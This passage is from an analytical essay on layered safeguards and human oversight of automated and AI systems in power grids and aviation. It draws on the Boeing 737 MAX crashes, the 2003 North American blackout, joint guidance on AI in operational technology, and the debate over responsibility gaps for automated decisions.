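People at any layer can relax in this way. Testers may release a tool with known faults because an operator will review its plans, and the operator may approve a doubtful plan because the tool passed its tests. Engineers may set loose limits because relays protect the lines, and a complaints office may reject an appeal because a trained official has already looked at the case. Each decision is reasonable if the other layers work as well as people assume, but perhaps nobody has checked whether they do.

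A layer can also weaken the next one by triggering it too often. In April 2025, two men allegedly got firearms past both the AI scanners and the manual searches at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms may have tired the staff and made them stop taking the scanner seriously.

Layers can strengthen each other too. An operator's reports can improve the next round of testing, and an audit can give reviewers a reason to stay careful. To find out which effect is stronger, a company has to measure the layers together, for example by planting wrong plans in a simulator with the automatic limit on and then off.

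### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how an untested assumption about one layer of protection can remove others. MCAS, the flight-control software involved, was not AI, but as with many AI systems, it acted by itself and its human operators, the pilots, could step in.

The aircraft's larger engines tended to raise its nose at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. When a sensor indicated a high angle during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. Another pair of switches cut power to the stabilizer's motor.

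On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right one, and all 157 people on board died.

Indonesia's accident investigator set out how the design came to depend on the pilots in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). In outline, the reasoning went like this:

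1. If MCAS moved the stabilizer wrongly, the pilots would quickly notice and correct it using skills they already had.
2. The failure therefore counted as "major" in normal flight, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".
3. For a "major" failure, the rules did not require a second sensor or the more rigorous forms of failure analysis.
4. MCAS could therefore rely on one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

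The safety rating set how often a failure was allowed to happen. A "major" failure could have a probability of up to 1 in 100,000, while a "hazardous" one had to stay below 1 in 10 million. KNKT put the sensor failure rate in the new fleet at about one per million flight hours, which was low enough for "major" but about ten times too high for "hazardous". The estimate is rough because the fleet was new, but it shows how much protection depended on what designers expected of the pilots.

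Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this movement, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The pilots in the tests therefore didn't face the fault's other effects. On the real flights, these included a shaking control column, which warned of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

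KNKT also found that the tests covered stabilizer movements of only up to 0.6 degrees, although Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. The tests left out repeated activation too. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed this and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that flight crews would fully correct each movement.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond quickly. KNKT reports that Boeing followed guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, which allowed three seconds for a response. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the assumed time as four seconds to recognise the problem and complete the procedure. It cites an international review by aviation authorities that found no studies supporting the FAA's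 guidance on reaction times.

Boeing already had evidence that four seconds could be too few. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 that repeated this result, and Boeing could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is openly critical, but these points come from Boeing's documents.

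KNKT found that the captain on the fatal Lion Air flight pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation. But a different crew, who had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous day, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was wrong, about 55 times the four seconds Boeing had assumed. According to the House committee, it was a third pilot, travelling in a spare cockpit seat, who recognised the problem. The crew on the fatal flight never recognised it, and their manuals didn't mention MCAS.

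The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft remained badly out of balance. Data from the last half minute suggest that they turned the power back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. Choosing the right procedure was therefore not enough once the earlier movements had built up.

The sensor fault triggered MCAS and also produced the alerts that made MCAS harder to identify. KNKT suggests that the noise of the shaking column may have hidden the sound of the stabilizer wheel turning. The software and the pilots were nominally separate layers of protection, but the same broken part disabled the software and overloaded the pilots.

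Other safeguards had weakened too. An alert that the two sensors disagreed was supposed to work on every 737 MAX, but a software error disabled it on aircraft without an optional display, including Lion Air's. Boeing discovered the error but decided that it did not put safety at risk, partly because other maintenance alerts were available, and postponed the fix to a later update. KNKT concluded that the missing alert made it harder for Lion Air's engineers to find the faulty sensor. After the flight on 28 October, the captain reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude but not the shaking control column or the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful facts.

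In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. At a meeting in June 2016, staff considered a false high reading and decided against a redesign, partly because "other systems will be reacting to the failure". These systems included the stick shaker, whose false warning later added to the pilots' confusion.

The crews and the airline also made mistakes. KNKT criticises Lion Air's maintenance and describes a first officer who struggled to find the right checklist and to control the aircraft. The crew on 28 October landed safely, so better pilots might have prevented both crashes. But the safety rating depended on ordinary pilots responding correctly almost every time, and only one of the three crews who faced the fault recovered. The NTSB argues that a design should limit the consequences of human error. It recommended that manufacturers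 who count on a prompt response consider every alert that could accompany the failure.

Boeing's solution included stronger automatic limits on MCAS. Shepardson (2019) reported that it could no longer operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Differences of 20 and 59 degrees would both have blocked it. Comparing the sensors would not help if both were wrong by a similar amount, but limiting MCAS to one activation might still reduce the damage.

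### Guidance for power stations and waterworks

On 3 December 2025, the NSA announced that cybersecurity agencies from seven countries had issued joint guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps and switches (NSA, 2025). The lead agencies, CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia, help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

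The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, warning that a problem can otherwise escalate before operators know about it. If an AI changes the control logic itself, companies should therefore build in points where a person must intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor, or a change in the state of the plant could trigger the intervention.

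In the invented control room, this could mean that the tool carries out routine switching by itself until a line passes 90% of its rated current or two sensors on the line disagree. It would then have to wait for the operator. This trigger has an advantage over a rule based on the tool's own confidence, because it doesn't depend on the tool detecting its own failures. But an intervention point that leaves the operator four seconds to understand the situation would repeat Boeing's mistake.

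CISA and ASD's ACSC also want companies to set thresholds for switching from AI to conventional automation or manual control. A threshold for a physical quantity, such as the temperature of a line, can trigger the switch immediately, but one for the AI's accuracy works more slowly because the company first has to find out which outputs were wrong.

Switching from the AI to a fallback is safe only if the fallback still works. Like Bainbridge, the guidance warns that staff may lose manual skills, and it advises training them to check the AI's outputs against other sensors or their own senses. Incident plans should also explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

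Another recommendation is to limit what the AI can do. Companies can send data out of the control network to a separate AI system that has no standing access to the network. A tool that predicts when a generator will need maintenance can work this way because it only needs to read measurements. If its prediction is wrong, engineers may replace a part too early or too late, but the tool cannot shut down the generator.

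The guidance is strictest about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Its main reason is that they can produce plausible but false information. They are also hard to audit and usually include some deliberate randomness, so the same input may produce different outputs. According to the guidance, companies will probably use large language models mostly in business networks, and other kinds of machine learning closer to the equipment.

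Language models have improved considerably in the year since, so the argument based on their inventing information is now weaker. A company would still need evidence that a model behaves correctly in the rare emergencies where a safety decision matters, and good average accuracy doesn't provide that. The guidance is voluntary and includes no test results showing how often its human intervention points would prevent an accident.

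The line between making a safety decision and informing one is also hard to draw. Suppose a language model on the office network summarises a substation's maintenance log and leaves out a switch that has jammed twice. An engineer reads the summary and approves the substation for use that night. The model never touched the control network, and a person made the decision. To catch the omission, the company would need to send the engineer the record of jammed switches separately from the summary.

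## How errors spread through critical infrastructure

In a power grid, a small error can do harm far from where it was made. If an incomplete maintenance log leaves an engineer unaware that a switch has jammed, the direct result may be an outage at one substation. But the substation's load then moves to other lines, and their operators may be relying on the same log.

### What AI does in grid control rooms now

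Software in power grid control rooms forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms, raises alarms when equipment changes state, and recommends actions. It also runs contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of a line or generator to find what would overload next. Grid companies normally aim for "N-1" security, meaning the grid can lose any one component and keep working.

Most AI in grid operations informs people rather than controlling equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes forecasting and decision-support systems that can give operators recommendations in real time. A transmission operator already uses a similar system, GridOptions. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, reports that California's grid operator is testing a large language model on requests for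 planned maintenance. *Market Insight*, from the market research firm Verdantix, finds that adoption is growing quickly in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control.

Progress from trial to daily use is slow. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about trials at a large US grid operator, concluded that AI's potential would take time to realise fully. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 78% of US utility innovation leaders said they were using at least one AI application to address the demand for new grid connections. But 84% of organisations needed more than a year to take a project from pilot to full rollout.

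The same press release describes AI that works too fast for a person to approve each action, though on the customer's side of the grid. In a British pilot in December 2025, software cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute during simulated grid strain. National Grid Partners has invested in the software's maker, and a simulation doesn't show how the software would behave in a real emergency.

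Regulators are only now finding out how much AI utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI every six months, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Utilities increasingly use AI for tasks such as inspections, outage modelling and customer service. An official called a possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems a "new risk category". Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that the audit covers gas, water and electric utilities.

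In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). They want to know how much human oversight each system has and which outside vendors are involved (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The vendor question matters because a list of each utility's tools could look varied even if several came from the same supplier.

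### Four ways an error spreads

Errors can spread when one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose an AI forecasts that a line will carry 900 megawatts tomorrow afternoon. The line can carry 950, and the true figure will be 1,000. The contingency analysis starts from the forecast and finds no overload, so the switching tool proposes no plan. An operator who compares the three screens finds that they agree, but all three depend on the same forecast. The systems can also drop information about uncertainty. The forecast may have come with a range of 850 to 1,050 megawatts, but the contingency analysis passes on only "no overload".

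*Many operators share a model or a data source.* Neighbouring power companies may buy the same tool for forecasting demand, or different tools that use the same weather data. If an unusual heat wave pushes demand above all their forecasts, they all run short of power on the same afternoon. A company that runs short can normally buy from its neighbours, but in this case they have nothing to spare.

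*Human responses become training data.* *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, a developer's blog post, describes an assistant that learns from grid operators' decisions, partly to preserve the expertise of those about to retire. It could also preserve their mistakes. The operator who catches 60% of wrong plans and cancels 4% of sound ones approves 932 plans a week, of which 20, or about 2%, are wrong. Though few, these wrong plans may all be of a kind that this operator tends to miss.

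Events on the grid may not expose those 20 plans either. If no other line fails that day, a plan that leaves the grid unable to survive the loss of one more line causes no trouble, and the log records it as a plan that an expert approved and that worked. If the provider trains the next version on that log and sells that version to nine other companies, the operator's blind spot spreads to their control rooms too.

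*Faults spread through the physical network.* When a power line disconnects, its load moves to other lines almost at once. People can switch off a faulty forecast or stop using a bad dataset, but they can't pause the current while they work out what happened.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software was conventional, not AI, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* shows in unusual detail how computer, human and power-line failures combined.

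The computer problems started at MISO, the regional organisation that monitored the grids of several companies, including the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to estimate the voltages and flows throughout it, and contingency analysis needs that estimate. At about 12:15, the error in the estimate was too large because the model still included a line that was out of service.

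While looking for the problem, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the model and had a good result by 13:00, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.

MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed in a neighbouring region, and the estimator could not find a solution without that information. When an engineer asked about that line at 15:09, an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. Another 20 minutes passed before somebody telephoned the neighbouring region to check. MISO's tools were not fully working again until 16:04.

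At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. The server running it failed at 14:41, and the software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, the operators' screens, which normally updated every 1 to 3 seconds, took up to 59 seconds to update.

Most of FirstEnergy's measurements were still correct, and the company was still sending them to MISO and to a neighbouring utility, AEP. The operators could have checked the grid by going through their displays one at a time, but they didn't know they needed to. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so a lack of alarms could mean either that the grid was healthy or that the software had stopped. Automatic pages did reach the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that every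 process was running and believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

At 14:32, AEP telephoned FirstEnergy about a line the two companies shared, which had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had no record of it. At 15:19, AEP called again with confirmation from its substation, and a FirstEnergy operator replied that he saw no problem because he had received no alarms. A minute later, AEP, misled by the missing alarms at FirstEnergy, decided to treat its own correct readings as a "fluke".

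Then three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected:

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% |

No line was carrying more than its emergency rating, but each failure increased the load on the others. When Hanna-Juniper disconnected, the load on Star-South Canton jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating. MISO had received the signal that Harding-Chamberlin's circuit breakers had opened, but its software showed this as a change in some switches, not as the loss of a line. Another MISO tool, which monitored key routes, still counted the line as available and so predicted no overload.

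At 15:42, about 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, a FirstEnergy operator told the IT staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." By 15:46, the only way left to prevent the blackout was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, roughly an eighth of FirstEnergy's load. Nobody tried this, and it may already have been too late.

Smaller lines failed next, and at 16:06 the Sammis-Star line disconnected, closing the main high-voltage route from eastern to northern Ohio. Its load shifted to lines in neighbouring areas and overloaded them. Protective relays disconnected lines and generators, which pushed more load onto those that remained. The cascade was essentially over by 16:13, seven minutes after it began.

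In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, which they could have corrected beforehand. It rejects the alarm processor's failure as an explanation. The evidence supports this. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, the company had already decided to replace the control system, and it had left trees standing under its lines.

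### What carries over to AI

When an AI tool goes silent, operators can mistake a failure for a quiet grid, as they can with an alarm. If the control-room tool stops recommending plans, it may have found nothing to improve or it may have frozen. FirstEnergy's diagnostics confirmed only that its programs were running. A better test would feed a made-up overload into the tool every few minutes and check that the right warning reaches the operator's screen.

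That test works less well when an AI gives a wrong answer. A stalled program produces nothing, but a forecasting model with bad data usually still produces a number, which may look reasonable. MISO's state estimator compared its model with the measured flows and reported when the two didn't match. An AI that goes straight from data to a recommendation has no such check unless somebody adds one, for example by running each recommendation through a conventional simulation of the grid.

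Knuckey, writing in the trade press, warns that AI could bring random behaviour into systems designed to be predictable. Predictable design lets engineers repeat a failure and study it, but it didn't make FirstEnergy's alarm software reliable. The company's IT staff had never seen it fail this way and didn't know how to fix it. MISO's route-monitoring tool was conventional too, and it gave outdated results without warning that they were wrong.

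FirstEnergy's second server didn't help because the fault transferred to it along with the work. An AI backup that runs the same model on the same data has the same weakness. A simpler program with its own measurements may be a better backup, even if it is less accurate under normal conditions, because a backup has to work when the main tool fails. Operators could also take over manually if they have kept their skills.

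The blackout also shows why an AI's data source matters. An assistant that read FirstEnergy's alarm list would have reported no problems, whereas one that read the measurements could have detected that a major line had stopped carrying power.

### Ten operators and one tool

Suppose ten companies run neighbouring parts of a power grid, and each uses an AI tool that has a 1% chance of failing in a difficult event such as a heat wave. They could use ten tools that fail independently, or share one tool that either works or fails for all of them.

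| In one event | Ten independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| At least one company's tool fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Three or more fail | 0.011%, or once in about 8,800 events | 1%, or once in 100 events |
| All ten fail | Practically never | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average number of failures is the same whether the companies share one tool or use separate ones, so a company that looked only at its own tool would see no difference. Which arrangement is safer depends on how many failures the grid can absorb. If the companies can cover for two neighbours but not for three, a shared tool is about 88 times as likely as separate tools to cause a collapse.

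If a single failure can bring down the whole grid, however, ten independent tools are nearly ten times as dangerous as one shared tool, because any of the ten can fail. In 2003, trouble in Ohio went unchecked because one utility's alarms had failed, even though AEP, a neighbouring utility, had working instruments. Using different tools helps only if a neighbour whose tools work can persuade the utility in trouble to act, or has the authority to act for it.

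A shared tool may be more reliable than independent ones, since ten companies can pay for more testing than one. But it would have to fail only once in about 8,800 events to match the independent tools' risk of three or more failures. If it failed once in 500 events, the average number of failures would be a fifth of that with independent tools, but three or more companies would still lose their tools almost 18 times as often.

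Even partly shared risk can make joint failures much more common. Suppose the companies use different tools that rely on one weather service, and that this service accounts for a tenth of each tool's 1% risk, while the rest is independent. The service would then cause all ten companies' tools to fail in one event in 1,000. Three or more tools would fail together about once in 920 events, more than nine times as often as if all the risk were independent.

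The three Ohio lines are a physical example of such a shared cause. N-1 security protects against losing one component at a time, and it works well if failures are unrelated. FirstEnergy's lines all ran above trees that had grown too tall, and losing one line made the next hotter, so it sagged lower. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force stresses that the failures were not random. The company's five-year tree-trimming cycle was normal in the industry, so other utilities could have had the same weakness.

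Companies could test how independent their tools are by running them all on the same unusual past days and counting how often several fail together. Comparing average accuracy wouldn't show this, because ten tools that are each right on 99% of days may all be wrong on the same 1%.

### RAND's simulations

Errors might also spread because many companies have AI, even if they don't share a tool. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, studied this using a simulated electricity market. Generators decide how much power to produce, and "load aggregators" decide how much to consume on behalf of groups of customers. Each tries to increase its own payoff. The simulation measures the result for everybody as

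welfare = benefit of consumption − cost of generation − λ × (gap between supply and demand)

where λ is a number large enough to make any gap expensive. At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to reconsider its decision. The chance that this operator chooses a particular action is proportional to exp(T × payoff). When T is high, the operator nearly always chooses the best action. When T is lower, it sometimes chooses a bad one.

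Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve generators and to the same number of aggregators, and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps. Operators with AI could choose any possible level of production or consumption, while the others could choose only levels close to their current one.

When few operators had AI, welfare rose slowly to its best level, just below zero on the model's scale, and mostly stayed there. As more operators had AI, welfare rose faster, but in more runs it then dropped towards a stable level of about −4.5 million. In the version of the game without AI differences, no run that settled at that level recovered.

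The cause was the size of rare mistakes. Suppose an operator without AI can change its output by at most 5 megawatts at a time, while one with AI can change it by 80. The next operator can correct a 5-megawatt mistake in one move, but an 80-megawatt mistake takes operators without AI 16 moves to correct, and somebody may make another mistake in the meantime. Operators without AI slowed the spread of errors because they couldn't do much harm in one step.

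The simulations also included AI that helped operators decide more often, lose their network connection less often, or choose the best action more reliably. The same drop occurred only when AI widened the range of actions, so the results are not evidence that AI makes grids worse in general.

These results are also weak evidence about real AI. The "AI" in the model is only a label for operators with more choices, and it doesn't forecast or learn. When the researchers reran an earlier version of the game, in which every operator had the full range of choices and nobody had AI, they found similar drops. The model has no power lines that can overload, so it can't produce a cascade like the one in 2003. The paper doesn't report how many of the 50 runs dropped in each case, and it gives the number of AI users in the best-behaved case as three in one place and six in another.

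Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or using AI only in positions where a mistake matters less, although no person in their model checks an AI's decisions. A limit on how far one decision could move the system kept it stable, and software can enforce such a limit without a reviewer. But when the operators with AI could also make only small changes, welfare settled at about −970,000, far better than the bad outcome but clearly below the best one. In the control room, a comparable limit might cap the number of switches the tool may change in an hour and send larger changes to the operator.

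### When human delay spreads the error

Leaving decisions to people can also let errors spread. Researchers at the French grid operator RTE, the US research institute EPRI and other organisations have warned that renewable energy and electric vehicles will make grids too complex and too fast for people to run without AI, E&E News reports. The time scales of the 2003 blackout and of the British pilot show where AI might help:

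| Event or action | Time |
|---|---|
| A protective relay disconnects a line | Milliseconds |
| Generators fall out of step after a severe fault | A few seconds or less |
| AI software reduces a data centre's load (British pilot) | Under a minute |
| Voltage collapses | Tens of seconds to minutes |
| MISO's state estimator runs, when switched on | Every 5 minutes |
| Grid operators reschedule power trades to relieve a line | 30 to 60 minutes |
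| FirstEnergy's staff report that their alarms have stopped | About 88 minutes |

Relays act fastest, but each one protects a single piece of equipment regardless of the effect on the rest of the grid. An operator can consider the whole grid but needs minutes. AI could be most useful between the two, for problems that develop over one to 15 minutes and involve several companies.

In Ohio, just over an hour passed between the first major line failure and the start of the cascade. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line to make the grid secure again, but the next line failed after 26. AEP spotted the overload on the Star-South Canton line and asked at 15:35 for 350 megawatts of relief. Such requests were usually for 25 to 50 megawatts, so operators stopped to check why this one was so large. Star-South Canton failed six minutes after the request.

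A careful reviewer should check an unusual request, but here the check used up the time that was left. Even if an AI had carried out AEP's request immediately, it wouldn't have saved the line. The task force later calculated that the requested relief would have had little effect, because most of the power on the line was serving local customers.

Operators could also have seen the danger without AI. An ordinary contingency analysis run right after 15:05 would have shown that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would overload another line. FirstEnergy didn't run one, and MISO's analysis tool wasn't working. For this blackout, keeping the existing tools running would have been at least as useful as adding a more advanced one.

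The case for using AI is stronger when there are too many possible failures for conventional analysis to examine. A model of the eastern North American grid at the time contained more than 55,000 lines and transformers. Testing the loss of each one takes about 55,000 simulations, but testing the loss of every pair takes about 1.5 billion, or over two weeks at 1,000 simulations a second. An AI trained on past simulations could pick out the most dangerous pairs to simulate in full. Those simulations would expose any false alarms, but would not reveal dangerous pairs that the AI missed.

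A faster warning helps only if operators act on it. FirstEnergy's operators dismissed several correct telephone calls because their own screens showed nothing wrong, and they might have dismissed an AI's warning too. According to the task force's simulations, cutting off up to 1,000 megawatts of demand before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service, but an operator would have had to agree to black out part of a city while conditions looked normal.

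Letting the AI cut off customers by itself would remove human hesitation, and could be worthwhile even if the AI were usually wrong. Suppose a regional blackout does 40 times as much harm as a local cut, and the AI is right once in every 20 cuts. Those 20 cuts together do half as much harm as the blackout they prevent. If the AI is right only once in 50, the cuts do more harm than they prevent. Nobody knows the real rate, since large cascades are too rare to measure it directly.

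Fast automatic responses can also combine to cause a new fault. On the 2003 grid, a sudden shortage of 1,000 megawatts lowered the frequency by about 0.03 hertz. If ten companies with identical tools each tried to correct the whole shortage, they would cut 10,000 megawatts of demand in total. The resulting surplus of 9,000 megawatts would raise the frequency by about 0.28 hertz, a disturbance nine times as large as the original. If a person had to approve each cut, an operator might call a neighbouring company first.

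The time available for human approval can shrink as a cascade develops. A ten-minute review could have finished in the 26 minutes between the first and second line failures in Ohio, but not in the nine and a half minutes between the second and third. After 16:06, no review could have kept up. For that stage, people have to decide beforehand which customers to disconnect and under what conditions. Some utilities already had conventional systems that cut off demand automatically when the voltage fell too far. Northern Ohio had few automatic safeguards, and they responded to falling frequency, which did not become a problem that afternoon until the cascade had begun.

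## Who is accountable when a person and an AI share a decision

If software cuts power to a district within seconds, under conditions someone set months earlier, nobody in the control room chose that district. Its residents will still ask who is responsible. They may want to know who caused the outage, who deserves blame, who owes them compensation or who must explain what happened, and each question can have a different answer.

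Suppose a broken sensor reports that a hot power line is cool, the tool recommends sending more electricity through it, and the operator approves. The operator helped cause the resulting outage, but doesn't deserve blame if every screen showed a cool line. The company may still owe compensation, because the law can make a business pay for some kinds of damage without proof of carelessness. The engineers who maintain the sensors may have to explain why they missed the fault, even if their explanation clears them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that such explanations get harder as systems become more complex.

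### What blame requires

People normally deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it, knew what they were doing, and had a fair chance to act otherwise. Ignorance is not always an excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule. The driver is still to blame, because drivers have a duty to know it.

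An operator who has ten seconds to review each switching plan has control only in the sense that they can click "reject". Ten seconds is too short to work out which plans to reject, so they have no fair chance to stop a subtle error. The manager who set that pace may meet all three conditions.

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for a harm. This differs from a harm for which many people are responsible. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights to warn the captain. Several people deserved some of the blame, though dividing it was difficult.

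### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create harms for which nobody is responsible. In outline:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it. This requires knowing how the machine will behave and being able to act on that knowledge.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for how they use it. If it does something else, the manufacturer answers for the defect.
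3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what happens during use. Its manufacturer can't predict or check everything it will do, and it has to make some mistakes in order to learn.
4. Its operator can't predict it either, and often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions, so it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible for them.

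In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, even if it had proved mathematically that waiting times would eventually reach their minimum.

The third premise needs updating because many of today's AI systems stop learning before release, and their providers can test the same version that customers will use. But no test covers every situation, so the argument can still work if it is based on how hard the system's behaviour is to predict.

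Matthias also considers having an expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because the machine is useful precisely where no expert is available. That objection doesn't apply to a hospital or control room that already has a reviewer. There, whether a responsibility gap exists depends on how much control the review actually gives the reviewer.

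### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the first premise. A driver who knows they may have an epileptic seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist has no control at the moment of the crash. They are still responsible, because they knowingly took the risk. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows it may kill civilians, though not when or where. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

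Matthias partly anticipated this objection. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings, but calls that "a different point". It is different because a choice can be right and still lead to harm. Suppose a hospital replaces a radiologist who misses 15 of every 100 cancers with an AI that misses 5. The hospital knows that the AI will fail some patients, but it has chosen well. Those five patients may deserve compensation and an explanation, although nobody did anything wrong. If the hospital had bought the AI without testing it, the objection would fully apply.

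Anyone who raises this objection also has to identify who made the choice. The chapter treats the user as the most obvious culprit, and this includes a person sitting in a self-driving car. That is reasonable if the person bought the car and switched on the system. But an employee whose job is to watch a test car chose much less, so by the same reasoning the employer is the main culprit.

The chapter argues that even if there were responsibility gaps, they might not matter much, because other things can serve the purposes of blame. Blame helps to prevent further harm and shows respect for victims, but a programmer can also prevent a repetition by repairing the system, and a funeral also affirms the value of the person who died. The point about repair assumes that somebody has a reason to fix the system, and blame and liability often provide that reason.

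### The moral crumple zone

People who can't find the right person to blame for a failure may blame the wrong one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest human operator.

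Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. But a valve had jammed open and was draining the reactor. The control room had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, and operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline blamed it mainly on human error.

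Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that these accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technician also had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. Her comparison suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

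### The Uber test car in Tempe

Both conditions held in the Uber crash described earlier, which killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she might seek charges against the safety driver.

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driver's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards it. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg in plain view under the street lights. A driver watching the road could have stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds.

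The investigators also found that Uber had removed or weakened several other protections:

- Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it drove the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
- After detecting an emergency, Uber's software held back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. It then applied hard braking only if this could still prevent the crash, not to make it less severe.
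- Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reports.
- Uber had cameras that could show whether its drivers were paying attention, but it rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where there was no crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB determines causes but doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

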